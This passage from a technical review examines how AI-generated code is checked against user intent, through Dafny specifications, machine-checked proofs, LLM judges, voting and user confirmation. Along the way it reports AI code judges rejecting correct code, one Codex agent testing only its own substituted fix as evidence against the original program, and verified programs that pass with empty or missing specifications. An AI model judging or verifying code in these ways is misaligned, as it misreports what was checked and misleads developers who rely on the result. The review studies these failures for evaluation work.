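  m in a && forall i :: 0 <= i < |a| ==> a[i] <= m
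}

method Max(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int) {
  m := 0;
}
```

The predicate is correct, but nothing connects it to the method. Without an `ensures` line, Dafny only has to prove that the method finishes without an error, so it accepts a program that always returns 0.

Adding the missing line doesn't help if the predicate is too weak:

```dafny
predicate MaxCorrect(a: seq<int>, m: int) { m >= 0 }

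method Max(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(a, m)
{
  m := 0;
}
```

For [5,3,7] the method still returns 0, and Dafny still accepts it. The predicate is also too strict, since it rules out −1, the correct answer for [-3,-1]. Checking the predicate against a few correct and incorrect outputs, as the methods for scoring specifications do, would reveal both faults.

To find out how often the proof and the specification come apart, Vempaty and colleagues reproduced another team's pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7. The model writes a program in Dafny, and a tool translates the program into Python. They sampled ten programs for each task:

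| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the verifier | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Of those accepted, has a postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Of those accepted, refers to a predicate in the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

For HumanEval, Dafny accepted 1,625 of 1,640 programs, but only about 31 of them referred to a predicate in the specification. Almost 95% had no postcondition.

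The prompt probably explains much of this. It included an example program, copied from the original study, that had no postcondition and listed expected outputs in `expect` statements. Dafny assumes these statements are true during verification and checks them only when the program runs. Claude's programs followed the same pattern. Vempaty and colleagues object to summarising the results with the acceptance rate, but they don't consider this pattern a defect of the pipeline, which worked as its designers described.

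That rate would be misleading. Only 1,270 of the 1,640 HumanEval programs passed the extended tests from EvalPlus, so at least 355 of the 1,625 accepted programs, more than one in five, must have failed them.

A missing reference does not show that a proof is empty. The first `Max` program above would fail this check, because it states its postconditions directly instead of naming a predicate, yet its proof establishes everything the user wants. About 3.4% of the accepted HumanEval programs had postconditions that didn't refer to the specification, and some of these may have been equally good. The check can also pass an empty proof, since naming a predicate that is true of everything still counts as a reference.

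Vempaty and colleagues built a pipeline that rejects any component without such a reference. On 208 simple tasks in Rust, it fully verified 1,080 of 2,080 programs, but 124 of those verified (11.48%) failed hidden tests. On 687 competition problems, it fully verified 1,545 of 6,870 programs, but 229 of those (14.82%) failed.

When a verified program fails a test, the obvious explanation is a weak specification, but the translation from Dafny to Rust could also have introduced an error, or the hidden tests could be wrong, as many were in SWE-Bench Pro. Vempaty and colleagues did not diagnose the individual failures, so the two percentages are not rates of bad specifications.

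Of the 1,316 verified competition programs that passed their tests, only 535 also passed a set of checks on their specifications, which compared the precondition with a reference and tried the postcondition on right and wrong outputs. The specifications of the other 781 probably didn't capture the problem, so the tests may be better evidence than the proofs that those programs match their prompts.

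### Crash proofs for 123 libraries

*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a project that avoided most of the difficulty of writing specifications. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash.

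Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the team converted these tests automatically into specifications. Fuzzing checks for crashes only on the inputs it tries, while the proof must show that no input can cause one. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points and every input under 64 MB. For each such input, the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion.

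There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, so no amount of fuzzing could establish this. The proofs are about 180 million lines of Rocq long. OpenNET gives 600,000 lines for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. During this work, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One bug in libexpat, a library that reads XML files, let certain inputs overflow a block of memory.

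The proofs guarantee little about whether a library does its job. An image library that decoded every photograph as a black square would satisfy the specification, unless the fuzz test included an assertion about the picture. However, OpenNET says Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the compression format zlib conforms to the format's published standard, which is much closer to full correctness.

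The proofs also cover only particular compiled files, built for RISC-V processors and a small C library called musl. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026), Leip points out that Anthropic acknowledges most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with a different C library, glibc. Fixing a bug in the source code helps users on every processor, but the proof doesn't apply to a file compiled for another processor, because that file contains different instructions. For example, the function that compares two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in the RISC-V version of musl, while the glibc version used on Leip's x86 processor takes 316.

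Leip's team has proved a security property for a program compiled for x86 with glibc, from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the processor matches the one in the team's development machine, that Linux never refuses a request for memory, and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. It states that every run that reaches the program's main function ends in a specified way. It also allows runs to crash earlier, while glibc is starting up, which a user who heard only that the program was "verified end to end" would probably not guess.

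### Security properties of Signal

A crash is unwelcome in almost any program, but the right security properties for a messaging app depend on its purpose. Signal is an encryption protocol used by the Signal app, WhatsApp and Google Messages. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, describe how Google DeepMind's agents proved properties of libsignal, the protocol's reference implementation:

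- Handshake secrecy: an eavesdropper can't learn the secret that two phones agree on at the start of a conversation.
- Authentication: a message comes from the person it appears to come from.
- Forward secrecy: someone who steals a phone's current keys can't use them to read earlier messages.
- Post-compromise security: a conversation can become private again after such a theft.

According to DeepMind's announcement, quoted in Schneier's *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026), an agent wrote the specifications in Lean with human guidance, and human experts reviewed every one. Other agents then wrote the proofs. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification, so an agent could not succeed by proving something easier.

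The paper reports about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor model. (The announcement, Kohli and Chaudhuri's *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (2026), gives over six million lines in its text but over three million in its page summary.) People have to trust about one line for every 250 that the kernel checks. That ratio is excellent, but 26,000 lines is still a lot to read carefully.

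The proofs cover much less than the whole library. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the team verified a small command-line program that is linked to libsignal, sets up one-to-one conversations and exchanges messages. The proofs exclude key generation, which is a significant gap because a protocol can't protect anyone whose keys are easy to guess. From 2006 to 2008, a faulty change in the Debian operating system left its encryption software with only about 32,000 possible keys of each type and size.

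The proofs also make assumptions about the cryptography. Symbolic proofs treat encryption as perfect, so an attacker can read a message only by obtaining the key. A symbolic proof covers the secrecy of the handshake against a future quantum computer. Computational proofs allow the attacker any efficient method, but assume that certain basic operations are hard to break. The computational proofs for Signal cover only attackers with ordinary computers. If somebody found a fast way to break one of those operations, the theorems would still be valid, but Signal's messages might not be private.

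The team also checked that the specifications could detect real mistakes. They put two old bugs back into test versions of the program and proved that each one violated a security theorem. This is the same idea as testing a specification on mutants, with the advantage that programmers had really made these errors. Two bugs are a small sample, but they show that the theorems aren't trivial.

### Whether people can review what remains

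Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove that its code is correct than have people review the code. If this worked, he argues, nobody would need to look at generated code, just as programmers don't look at the machine code that a compiler produces. He accepts that the challenge would then be getting the specification right, since somebody must still decide whether the proved properties are the ones that matter. But writing a specification is far quicker than writing a proof by hand, and he thinks AI could help translate between formal and ordinary language, with risks that are manageable.

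Programmers can ignore the machine code a compiler produces because they have written or read the source code, which has an exact meaning. When a model generates code from a prompt, the specification takes the place of the source code, so somebody has to read the specification just as carefully.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, doubts that people can reliably check claims of formal verification. The proofs need no review, but the definitions, models and provers do, and a mistake in any of them can undermine a claim about every input. A bug report is concrete, so a person can understand and check it. Keles therefore trusts someone who reports a bug more than someone who reports a verified system.

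That comparison is somewhat unfair to proofs, because a bug report shows that code is wrong, while a proof is meant to show that it is right. The usual alternative to a proof is a passing test suite. Tests also have a trusted base, including the expected outputs and the environment in which they run, and they leave most inputs unchecked. Parts of a proof's trusted base also become more reliable with use. Leip notes that many projects share the work of checking a processor model or a proof checker, so mainly the statements about each new program remain to be checked.

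Reviewing those statements can still be hard work. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how the company Succinct used Claude to formalise the theorems from a 30-page cryptographic argument. Claude wrote the proofs largely on its own, and they exposed an error in the original paper. People spent most of their effort on the definitions and theorem statements, which they had to review over dozens of rounds.

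Some of the errors were easy to overlook. Claude repeatedly swapped the order of "for every" and "there is", which can make a true statement false. For every list of numbers there is a number at least as big as all its entries, but no single number is at least as big as the entries of every list. Claude also defined attackers who lacked information that real ones would have, so the theorem would have left out the most dangerous ones. Dalal recommends that people write the trusted base by hand and use the model only for the proofs. The experiment used Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but a reviewer would still have to look for them.

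Keles's best argument is that the label "formally verified" means less now that AI has made proofs easy to produce. Earlier verified systems such as seL4 and CompCert went through extensive peer review, and other researchers built on them, so people could reasonably assume that the proved properties were worth proving. Keles guesses that AI has increased the volume of "verified" software a thousandfold. Few people can review it all, and the label is no longer evidence that anyone spent years thinking about the specification. Keles wants engineers to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified". For the 123 libraries, this would mean saying that certain test programs don't crash on inputs under 64 MB.

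A proof can also be one of several checks. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes agents that write security software in Ada/SPARK, a programming language with a verifier. After the proofs, the code has to reproduce published answers byte for byte, exchange data with established programs such as OpenSSH, and pass timing tests for leaks like the PIN checker's. The published answers are especially useful because they come from outside the project and can expose a misreading shared by the specification and the code, but most prompts have no published answers.

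## Model judges and agreement between independent versions

When nobody has published the answers, the quickest check is to show a language model the prompt and the code and ask whether they match. A model judge needs no tests, specification or proof, and it can find real faults. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, describes how Claude Haiku reviewed a function for the greatest common divisor that works like this:

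```python
def gcd(a, b):
    if b == 0:
        return a
    return gcd(a % b, b)
```

Claude traced gcd(35, 21) to gcd(14, 21) and showed that the next call had the same arguments, so the function never finishes. Claude then changed the last line to `gcd(b, a % b)`, and the repaired function returned 7. But model judges also object to correct code.

### Correct code that judges reject

Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge the reference solutions to more than 700 short Python tasks. When the prompt asked only for a yes or no, the models rejected between 20% and 48% of the solutions, depending on the model and the benchmark. When it also asked for an explanation and a fix, GPT-4o rejected 89% of the HumanEval solutions, up from 48%.

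A longer study by Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, covered five models and added a faulty version of every program. GPT-4o wrongly rejected these shares of the reference solutions:

| The prompt asks for | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| a verdict | 26.2% | 35.9% |
| a verdict and an explanation | 58.5% | 74.1% |
| a verdict, an explanation and a fix | 73.2% | 87.9% |

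Over the same three prompts, the share of faulty HumanEval programs that GPT-4o accepted fell from 2.4% to zero. The longer prompts made GPT-4o stricter rather than more accurate. The pattern was weaker for other models, and Mistral Small rejected fewer correct programs when it only had to add an explanation.

These two papers share their authors, benchmarks, prompts and two of their models, so the second extends the first rather than independently confirming it. With the verdict-only prompt, GPT-4o rejected 48% of the HumanEval solutions in the first paper and 26% in the second, so the exact rates deserve little weight.

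Jin and Chen sorted the explanations for 4,190 wrongful rejections. In about 48%, the model alleged a logic error, often without naming an input that would trigger it, and in 14% it invented a requirement. Jin and Chen think that asking for a fix leads the model to assume something is broken. This is plausible, but the order of the answer may also matter. All three prompts asked for the verdict first, so a model that doesn't reason before answering had to give its verdict before tracing the code.

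*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested whether model judges are more accurate when they explain before giving a verdict, using 114 pairs of correct and faulty circuits written in Verilog, a hardware description language. For three of the weaker models, putting the explanation first raised accuracy by 8 percentage points on average. Telling them to trace the circuit step by step, while still giving the verdict first, lowered accuracy by about one point. In one case, Gemma 4 answered "correct" and then accurately explained that the circuit computed the wrong function. Combining step-by-step tracing with explaining first raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70% to 86%.

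In their 2025 study, Jin and Chen also tried a prompt that has the model describe what the task requires, then what the code does, and compare the two before giving a verdict. With this prompt, GPT-4o accepted 85% of the correct HumanEval programs instead of 52%. However, the study included no faulty programs, so some of this gain could come from a greater tendency to accept any program, correct or not.

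### Newer judges and wrong labels

Farrag repeated the 2026 study with six small models from late 2026, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. They also rejected more correct code when they had to explain and fix it, but the rates were much lower:

| Share of "correct" programs rejected | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Five older models (averages of Jin and Chen's results) | 41.9% | 60.7% |
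| Six newer models, same scoring | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Six newer models, after an audit of the labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Six newer models, after further checks of disputed programs | 3.7% | 5.9% |

(The last two rows also include Java versions of the HumanEval tasks.)

The audit was necessary because some of the programs counted as correct were wrong. The released MBPP test code defined its assertions but never called them, so any program that loaded passed. One task asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input, and gives 4 as the answer for 5. But 4! is 24, which is not divisible by 5, so a judge would be right to reject the reference solution.

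Even after the audit, the models rejected 135 supposedly correct programs at least once when asked to explain and fix. Farrag found that 77 of these were defective and that the requirement was ambiguous for another 29. Much of the apparent over-correction was evidently due to wrong labels. The final 5.9% may still be slightly too low, because the search for defects concentrated on programs that a judge had rejected.

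A rejection still needs checking. Suppose 10 programs in 100 are wrong. At the lowest rates in the table, a judge that explains and fixes would reject 9.9 of the wrong programs and 5.3 of the right ones, so about one rejection in three would be a false fail. If only one program in 100 were wrong, about six rejections in seven would be false fails. The explanation and proposed fix help because they give a programmer something to run. When the judges correctly rejected faulty code, 93% of their fixes passed the task's tests.

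Jin and Chen's filter checks a judge's rejection automatically by running the original program and the judge's fixed version on the same inputs. It overturns the rejection if the two behave alike or the fix breaks something. In Farrag's replication, it overturned 62 of 195 rejections of Python programs labelled correct. In another 64 cases, the two programs gave different outputs on an input that the requirement allows. Under the requirement, the judge's fix was right in 57 of these cases and the program labelled correct was right in two.

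Letting the judge run code doesn't guarantee a better verdict. Farrag let OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra, execute Python while it reviewed HumanEval programs. The agent caught all 157 faulty programs but also rejected 26 of the 143 that the audit had passed. It ran commands in 171 reviews, and in 168 of those it first replaced the program with its own fix and tested only the fix, which can't show that the original program was wrong.

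A pass from these judges looks much more reliable than a fail, since they accepted only about 1% of the faulty programs. But most of those faults were small, deliberate changes to working code. On 42 circuits for which Mahmud had both a planted fault and a real mistake by a language model, the judges missed the planted fault in 9 of 504 reviews and the real mistake in 28. A program also counts as faulty in these benchmarks only if it breaks the requirement as the benchmark makers understood it, so the results are little evidence of whether a judge would notice that a user meant something else.

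Asking the same judge again doesn't help much. For each of three models, Mahmud took the majority verdict from five answers, and accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly. All five answers agreed for 93% to 94% of the circuits, so the models mostly repeated their mistakes.

### Reconstruction, round trips and voting

Agreement means more if the versions that agree were likely to go wrong in different ways. Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Clover*, compare three descriptions of one program: the code, its documentation in ordinary language, and its annotations, which are the formal preconditions and postconditions. A verifier checks the code against the annotations. For the other five checks, GPT-4 sees only one description and reconstructs another from it:

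| GPT-4 sees | It reconstructs | Comparison with the original |
|---|---|---|
| annotations | code | run both on the same inputs |
| documentation | code | run both on the same inputs |
| documentation | annotations | prove them equivalent in Dafny |
| annotations | documentation | ask GPT-4 |
| code | documentation | ask GPT-4 |

All six checks have to succeed. For example, the verifier accepts the `Max` program that always returns 0 if the postcondition requires only that the result not be negative. But if the documentation specifies the largest number in the list, GPT-4 will probably reconstruct code that returns 7 for [5,3,7], and the comparison will fail.

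Clover accepted 87% of the correct examples in a set of textbook Dafny programs and none of the deliberately wrong ones. It also found six incorrect programs in a human-written dataset. These are good results for GPT-4, but Sun and colleagues assume that the documentation is precise enough to determine a single result for every input, and an instruction like "remove duplicates" is not that precise.

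*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) describes a round-trip check that needs only the prompt. A model formalises a text, translates the result back into ordinary language, and formalises that translation without seeing the original. A solver then checks whether the two formal versions are equivalent. If they aren't, a model judges which step went wrong and tries to repair it.

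This catches mistakes in the first step only indirectly. For example, the model might formalise "find the largest number" as "the result is at least as large as every entry" and omit the requirement that the result be in the list. If the other two steps make no errors, they reproduce this formula exactly and the check passes. The check detects the mistake only if a later step departs from the formula, for instance because the model wrongly describes it as "the maximum". The check also fails if a later step garbles a correct formula.

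The check is somewhat informative in practice. On 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, a separate language model measured how much the meaning changed between the original and the back-translation. The change was 1.4 to 2.5 times as large for rules that failed the check as for rules that passed, probably because hard sentences cause errors at every step. Amrollahi and colleagues accept that both formal versions can agree and still misrepresent the text. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, also warn that round trips are not always a reliable sign of a correct translation.

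Voting is simpler. The model formalises the prompt many times, a solver groups the equivalent specifications, and the largest group wins.

### How correlated errors undo agreement

All three methods assume that two wrong versions will seldom be wrong in the same way, which would be true if their errors were independent. Suppose each version is wrong for 20% of prompts and, for simplicity, each prompt has only one possible wrong answer. If the errors are independent, two versions are both right for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of prompts and both wrong for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They agree for 68% of prompts, and 5.9% of these agreements (4/68) are wrong.

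Now suppose that one prompt in ten misleads every version, and that on all other prompts each version errs independently one time in nine. Each version is still wrong for 20% of prompts. But two versions are now both wrong for 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)² = 11.1% of prompts and both right for 0.9 × (8/9)² = 71.1%, so 13.5% of their agreements are wrong. With more versions the two cases move in opposite directions:

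| Versions that all agree | Wrong, if errors are independent | Wrong, if a tenth of prompts mislead every version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.9% | 13.5% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 16.7% |
| 10 | 0.0001% | 26.5% |

In the last column, unanimous agreement becomes less trustworthy as the number of versions grows. This is because one mistake is enough to break the agreement on an ordinary prompt, while the misleading prompts still get a unanimous wrong answer. A majority vote avoids this decline, but adding voters doesn't correct the answers to the tenth of prompts that are misleading.

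### A wrong specification that wins the vote

The 30 specifications that Dai and colleagues sampled for `can_arrange` show this happening with a single prompt, because the most common wrong version outvotes the right one. If r is the result, the two versions amount to this:

- Wrong (8 samples): r = −1, or (the list drops at r and nowhere later).
- Right (5 samples): (r = −1 or the list drops at r), and it drops nowhere later.

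The right and wrong versions differ only in their brackets. Every position in the list comes after −1, so the right version allows an answer of −1 only if the list's values never decrease, while the wrong version allows it for any list.

More samples would make the vote worse. If the model's true frequencies are 8/30 for the wrong version and 5/30 for the right one, the wrong version would be ahead after 300 samples more than 99% of the time.

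### Formalising the prompt in two languages

Dai and colleagues try to make the errors less alike by having the model express the same request in two artificial languages, which they build afresh for each task:

1. The model writes ten ordinary logical specifications, the seeds. Some or all of them may be wrong.
2. An algorithm cuts each seed into fragments in two different ways. The fragments from one set of cuts become the vocabulary of the first language, and those from the other set become the vocabulary of the second.
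3. A solver makes sure that both languages can express every seed, but that no seed has the same structure in both.
4. The model formalises the prompt ten times in each language.
5. The solver expands these versions into ordinary logic. It accepts one only if it can prove it equivalent to a version from the other language.

The third step does more than give the languages different words. If one language merely wrote "both" where the other wrote "and", the model could produce the same formula twice with the words exchanged, and the comparison would be another vote. The wrong specification for `can_arrange` could instead look like this in two suitable languages:

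```text
minus_one_or(drop_here_and(no_later_drop))
minus_one_or(and(drop_here, no_later_drop))
```

The first formula is a chain of three pieces, while the second has four pieces and a branch, so replacing names one for one can't turn one into the other. This is what Dai and colleagues mean when they require that there be no structure-preserving translation. The model has to work out from scratch how to express the request. For `can_arrange`, the versions that matched across the two languages were the correct ones.

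The researchers compared this method with voting and round trips on HumanEval+ (HumanEval with the additional EvalPlus tests) and LiveCodeBench. They used GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-Flash, the latter with and without extended reasoning. A specification counted as correct if it accepted every right output and rejected every mutant in the tests. Averaged over the three model settings, the results were:

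| | HumanEval+: accepted specifications that were correct | HumanEval+: tasks with an accepted specification | LiveCodeBench: accepted specifications that were correct | LiveCodeBench: tasks with an accepted specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 52% | 73% | 43% | 49% |
| Round trip | 49% | 65% | 28% | 52% |
| Two languages | 60% | 30% | 57% | 9% |

The paper reports that correctness improved by 12.0% on HumanEval+ and 42.9% on LiveCodeBench. These are relative gains over the best alternative in each setting, not percentage points. On HumanEval+, the accepted specifications rejected 98.6% of the mutants, compared with 92.8% for those from the best alternative. On LiveCodeBench, the shares were 96.2% and 78.3%. These rejection rates exclude specifications that rejected a correct output, so they measure only how well the method avoids specifications that are too loose.

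About four in ten accepted specifications were still not confirmed as correct, though a few of these may be right because the solver sometimes ran out of time. The method also accepted nothing for most tasks. This is partly justified, since the seeds included a correct specification for only 39% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 13% of the LiveCodeBench tasks. Voting accepted something for far more tasks than that, so many of its choices must have been wrong.

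Counting by task makes the trade-off clearer. Multiplying the averages for HumanEval+ gives a rough estimate of what each method delivers for 100 tasks:

| | Correct | Wrong or unconfirmed | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 24 | 49 | 27 |
| Two languages | 15 | 15 | 70 |

The first two columns weight every task equally, so they imply lower accuracy than the previous table, where tasks with many accepted specifications count for more. Using two languages removes about 34 bad specifications, but also nine good ones. This is probably worthwhile for someone who plans to verify code against the specifications, because a missing specification is easier to notice than a bad one. Using two languages also takes about 1.4 times as many tokens as voting.

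The two languages make errors somewhat less alike. When two specifications in ordinary logic were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25.2% of the time on HumanEval+, compared with 21.9% for pairs from the two languages. On LiveCodeBench, the rate fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. The difference in structure seems to matter, since the share of correct specifications fell by a relative 15% when the researchers built each language from half the seeds and dropped the third step.

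### A reading that every version shares

Most of the wrong specifications that passed the check came from tasks where none of the seeds was right. Both languages are made from the same seeds, so they can reflect the same misunderstanding. If all ten seeds implement "remove duplicates" as keeping one copy, both languages will contain the pieces for S_keep, and the solver will correctly prove the two results equivalent.

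The other methods would probably accept it too. In a round trip, S_keep becomes the description "return each number in the list once", which becomes S_keep again. In Clover, GPT-4 would use the documentation, the annotations or both to reconstruct code that keeps one copy of each number. A model judge would most likely read the prompt the same way and approve the code. Earlier, the 20 programs that DeepSeek-V3 wrote for "repeating" connections agreed with one another but were all wrong.

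Changing the notation can produce an interpretation that the model rarely uses, as it did with the empty word in the rotation task. Using models from different companies may also help, although the best groups of three in Mahmud's study were barely more accurate than the best single judge. But every version still starts from the same prompt, so if the prompt doesn't mention last year's spoiled survey, any number of models can agree on [1,2,3,4] without giving the user a reason to look for respondent 2.

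## Asking the user to confirm the specification

Asking the user whether [1,2,3,2,4] should give [1,2,3,4] would reveal the problem. The user with the survey can answer this without reading any code. But a tool has to find that question among the many it could ask, and the user has to answer it correctly.

### Choosing between programs with examples

*TiCoder* is a system that asks users about concrete examples. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) tried it on simulated users, and Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, later tried it on real ones. It works like this:

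1. A language model writes many candidate programs for the prompt. It also writes many tests, each with an input and a proposed output.
2. TiCoder runs every candidate on every test.
3. It picks the test that splits the candidates most evenly and asks the user whether the proposed output is right.
4. The user answers yes, no or undefined. "Undefined" means that the program doesn't need to handle that input.
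5. After a yes, TiCoder discards the candidates that return a different output. After a no, it discards those that return the proposed one. After "undefined", it keeps them all.
6. After a few rounds, the user gets the remaining programs and the approved tests.

Lahiri illustrates this with the prompt "Find the shared elements from two lists." Suppose the model writes three candidates:

```python
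sorted(set(a) & set(b))                # A
[n for n in a if n in b]               # B
[n for n in a for m in b if n == m]    # C
```

| Lists | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] | [2,3] | [2,3] | [2,3] |
| [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] | [2] | [2,2] | [2,2,2,2] |

In Lahiri's dialogue, the user approves [2,3] for the first pair of lists and rejects [2,2] for the second, because each shared number should appear only once. The approval removes none of these three candidates, and the rejection removes only B. C survives because the rejection rules out [2,2] without giving the correct output. In another version of TiCoder, the user types the correct output, and typing [2] for the second pair would remove both B and C.

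A shopkeeper who wants to pair off identical items would approve [2,2], which leaves only B. But B is wrong for the shopkeeper too, because given [1,2,2] and [2,3], it returns two 2s when the second list has only one 2 to pair off.

### The study with 15 people

Fakhoury and colleagues gave 15 people three short Python tasks. Each task came with five programs, and the participants had to find the only correct one. They did one task without help, one after judging two proposed outputs, and one after typing the outputs for two inputs themselves:

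| | Correct | Average time | Reported mental load (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 40% | 328 s | 45 |
| Judge two outputs | 84% | 284 s | 28 |
| Type two outputs | 64% | 254 s | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% is statistically significant, as are both reductions in mental load. The rise to 64% and the differences in time could be due to chance.

Each row is based on only about 15 attempts. Lahiri calls the participants professional developers, but nine of the 15 came from universities. The researchers also made sure that every task had a correct program and that each test would expose at least one faulty program. In ordinary use, the model may write no correct program, or no test that reveals the mistake.

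Some participants gave wrong answers. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1,2,4,6] the answer is 0, and everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output approved it. When participants had to type the output, half of them typed 3. A wrong answer like this removes every correct program, so the user has to choose among wrong ones. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore consider it essential to let users skip a question.

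They also tested TiCoder on a larger scale, taking answers from the benchmark's reference solution instead of a user. On MBPP, the share of tasks for which GPT-4's top-ranked program was correct rose from 67% to 82% after one answer and to 84% after five. These figures are upper limits because users may misread the question.

### Judging general assertions

An assertion covers every input, so approving one good assertion could replace many questions about examples. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can judge assertions. In the study, 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, saw a series of short HumanEval functions, each with its description and an assertion written by a language model. They had to assume that the function was correct and decide whether the assertion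 was correct too.

Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is about chance. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Experience with Python or with assertions made no detectable difference.

One function, `has_close_elements`, checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. Kaufman and colleagues discuss an assertion for it that is equivalent to this one, where `ret` is the function's result:

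```python
if ret:
    assert any(abs(m - n) < threshold
               for m in numbers for n in numbers if m != n)
```

The assertion has two errors. It is too loose because it checks nothing when the function returns False, so a program that always returns False passes. It is also too strict because `m != n` excludes pairs of equal numbers, when it should only stop an element from being compared with itself. For the list [2.0, 2.0] and a threshold of 0.5, the right answer is True, but the assertion finds no pair to compare and rejects that answer.

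Only 17.6% of the participants who saw an incorrect assertion for this function recognised it as incorrect. About 14 people judged each assertion on average, so the figures for single functions are rough. Still, the error is easy to miss, because `m != n` looks like a natural way to express "two numbers" and is wrong only for lists that contain a repeated number.

Ten more programmers thought aloud while judging assertions, and they often compared an assertion with the description clause by clause. This works well when a clause is missing, but less well when every clause is present and one has a slightly different meaning. In 18 of the 29 cases where the programmers judged an assertion incorrect, they worked through a counterexample. They usually did so to confirm an existing suspicion, so this approach is little help with an incorrect assertion that looks fine.

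Explanations in ordinary language didn't help overall. Accuracy was 54% when the explanation left out part of what the assertion required and 63% when there was no explanation. That difference could be due to chance, but accuracy was significantly lower with incomplete explanations than with exact ones. Confidence was significantly higher with incomplete explanations (4.25) than with none (3.99).

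Users also make mistakes when they check assertions. In the study, they accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones. If 80% of a model's assertions were correct, then at those rates about 85% of the approved assertions would be correct, which is a small gain for the effort. About two-thirds of the rejected assertions would also be correct.

Kaufman and colleagues count an assertion as correct if it never rejects a right output, so the 74% and 49% only measure how well people detect assertions that are too strict. One of their correct assertions is for the shared-elements function:

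```python
assert all(i in l1 and i in l2 for i in ret) and ret == sorted(set(ret))
```

This assertion accepts an empty list for every input, the same fault that expert reviewers missed in the Dafny specification for this task. Yet the 92% of participants who approved it count as having judged it accurately. Participants also rated how fully each assertion described the function's behaviour. For the correct assertions, these ratings correlated only weakly with the number of bugs the assertions could catch (rank correlation 0.18).

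### Why examples seem easier

The difference between examples and formulas probably explains part of the gap between the two studies. A user can judge an example by working out one answer, but to find a mistake in a formula they have to find an input on which it fails, and the formula doesn't show which input that is.

The shared-elements function shows the difference well, because Kaufman and colleagues also had an incorrect assertion for it:

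```python
assert ret == sorted([v for v in l1 if v in l2 and ret.count(v) == 1])
```

Only 10% recognised that the assertion was wrong. For the lists [1,1,2] and [1,4] and the correct output [1], the assertion compares [1] with [1,1] and fails. Most people could probably confirm within seconds that [1] is the right output, and a computer could then run the assertion on this example and find the error. A tool could therefore ask users to judge examples and use their answers to test assertions.

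But the 84% and the 49% also measure different things. The TiCoder participants chose from a short list of programs that their answers had made shorter, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such help. Kaufman and colleagues compared correct assertions with incorrect ones and had no group that worked without assertions. People also judge code badly, as the 40% baseline in the TiCoder study shows.

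Neither study presented the same mistakes both as examples and as formulas, so it is uncertain how much examples help. Examples can mislead people, as the list [1,2,4,6] did. Fakhoury and colleagues note that participants might not have caught the mistake if TiCoder had proposed 3 for that list. Participants in both studies also judged code against somebody else's request, whereas the survey user has a reason to look and might spot respondent 2 at once.

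### Specifications that users can read

Another approach is to write the specification in a language close to the user's own. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, built a system called Astrogator for Ansible, a language for configuring remote computers. Its specifications look like this:

```text
move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"
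```

A prompt such as "copy a file from /path/a to /path/b" could mean copying within the remote computer, or between it and the controller (the computer that runs Ansible) in either direction. Astrogator's language makes the user's choice explicit.

It also hides details that the user may not know. A user can write `install numpy`, and Astrogator looks up the package's name on each operating system, such as `python3-numpy` on Debian. Asking the user to approve that name would achieve little, because someone who doesn't know it can't tell whether it is right.

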